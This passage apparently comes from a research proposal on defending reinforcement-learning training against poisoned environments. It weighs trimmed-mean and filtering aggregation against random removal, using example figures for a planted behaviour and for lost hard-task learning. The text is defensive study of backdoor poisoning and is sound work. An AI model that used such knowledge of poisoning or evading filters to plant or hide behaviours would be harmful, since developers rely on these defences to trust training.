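where $b_{\text{clean}}$ comes from training with the plain average and no poison. For the clean runs, let $h$ be the pass rate on hard test tasks and $h_0$ its value before training. The proportion of hard-task learning lost is

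$$\frac{h_{\text{average}} - h_{\text{rule}}}{h_{\text{average}} - h_0}.$$

Suppose the planted behaviour appears in 60% of tests under plain averaging, 10% without poison and 35% under a trimmed mean. The trimmed mean has removed half of the poison's effect. If plain averaging raises the hard pass rate from 2% to 22% and the trimmed mean raises it only to 12%, the trimmed mean has also removed half of the hard-task learning. Experimenters should report $h$ for the poisoned runs as well, because a rule might suppress hard tasks only when a poisoned gradient changes which environments look typical.

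With 500 test tasks, sampling error on each of those hard pass rates would be about two percentage points, so a ten-point difference would be clear. Variation between training runs could be larger, as the Llama result suggests. Testing five aggregation methods and the random control on four versions of the two environments to be poisoned, at two levels of difficulty and with three seeds, would require 144 runs, which is feasible only with small models.

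Any filtering rule must be compared with random removal, because a rule that discards many gradients will weaken a planted behaviour just by reducing how much the model trains on it. If the rule removes more poison than random removal does for the same loss of hard-task learning, it distinguishes poison from hard tasks to some extent. If it does no better, the developer could achieve the same result by training less on every purchased environment.

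The logs should record how much of each environment's gradient the rule kept, separately for silent and active steps. This would show whether a rule suppresses hard tasks because they rarely succeed or because their gradients point in a different direction from the others. Larger groups and longer averages could fix the first problem, but the second would require more environments that teach the same skill.
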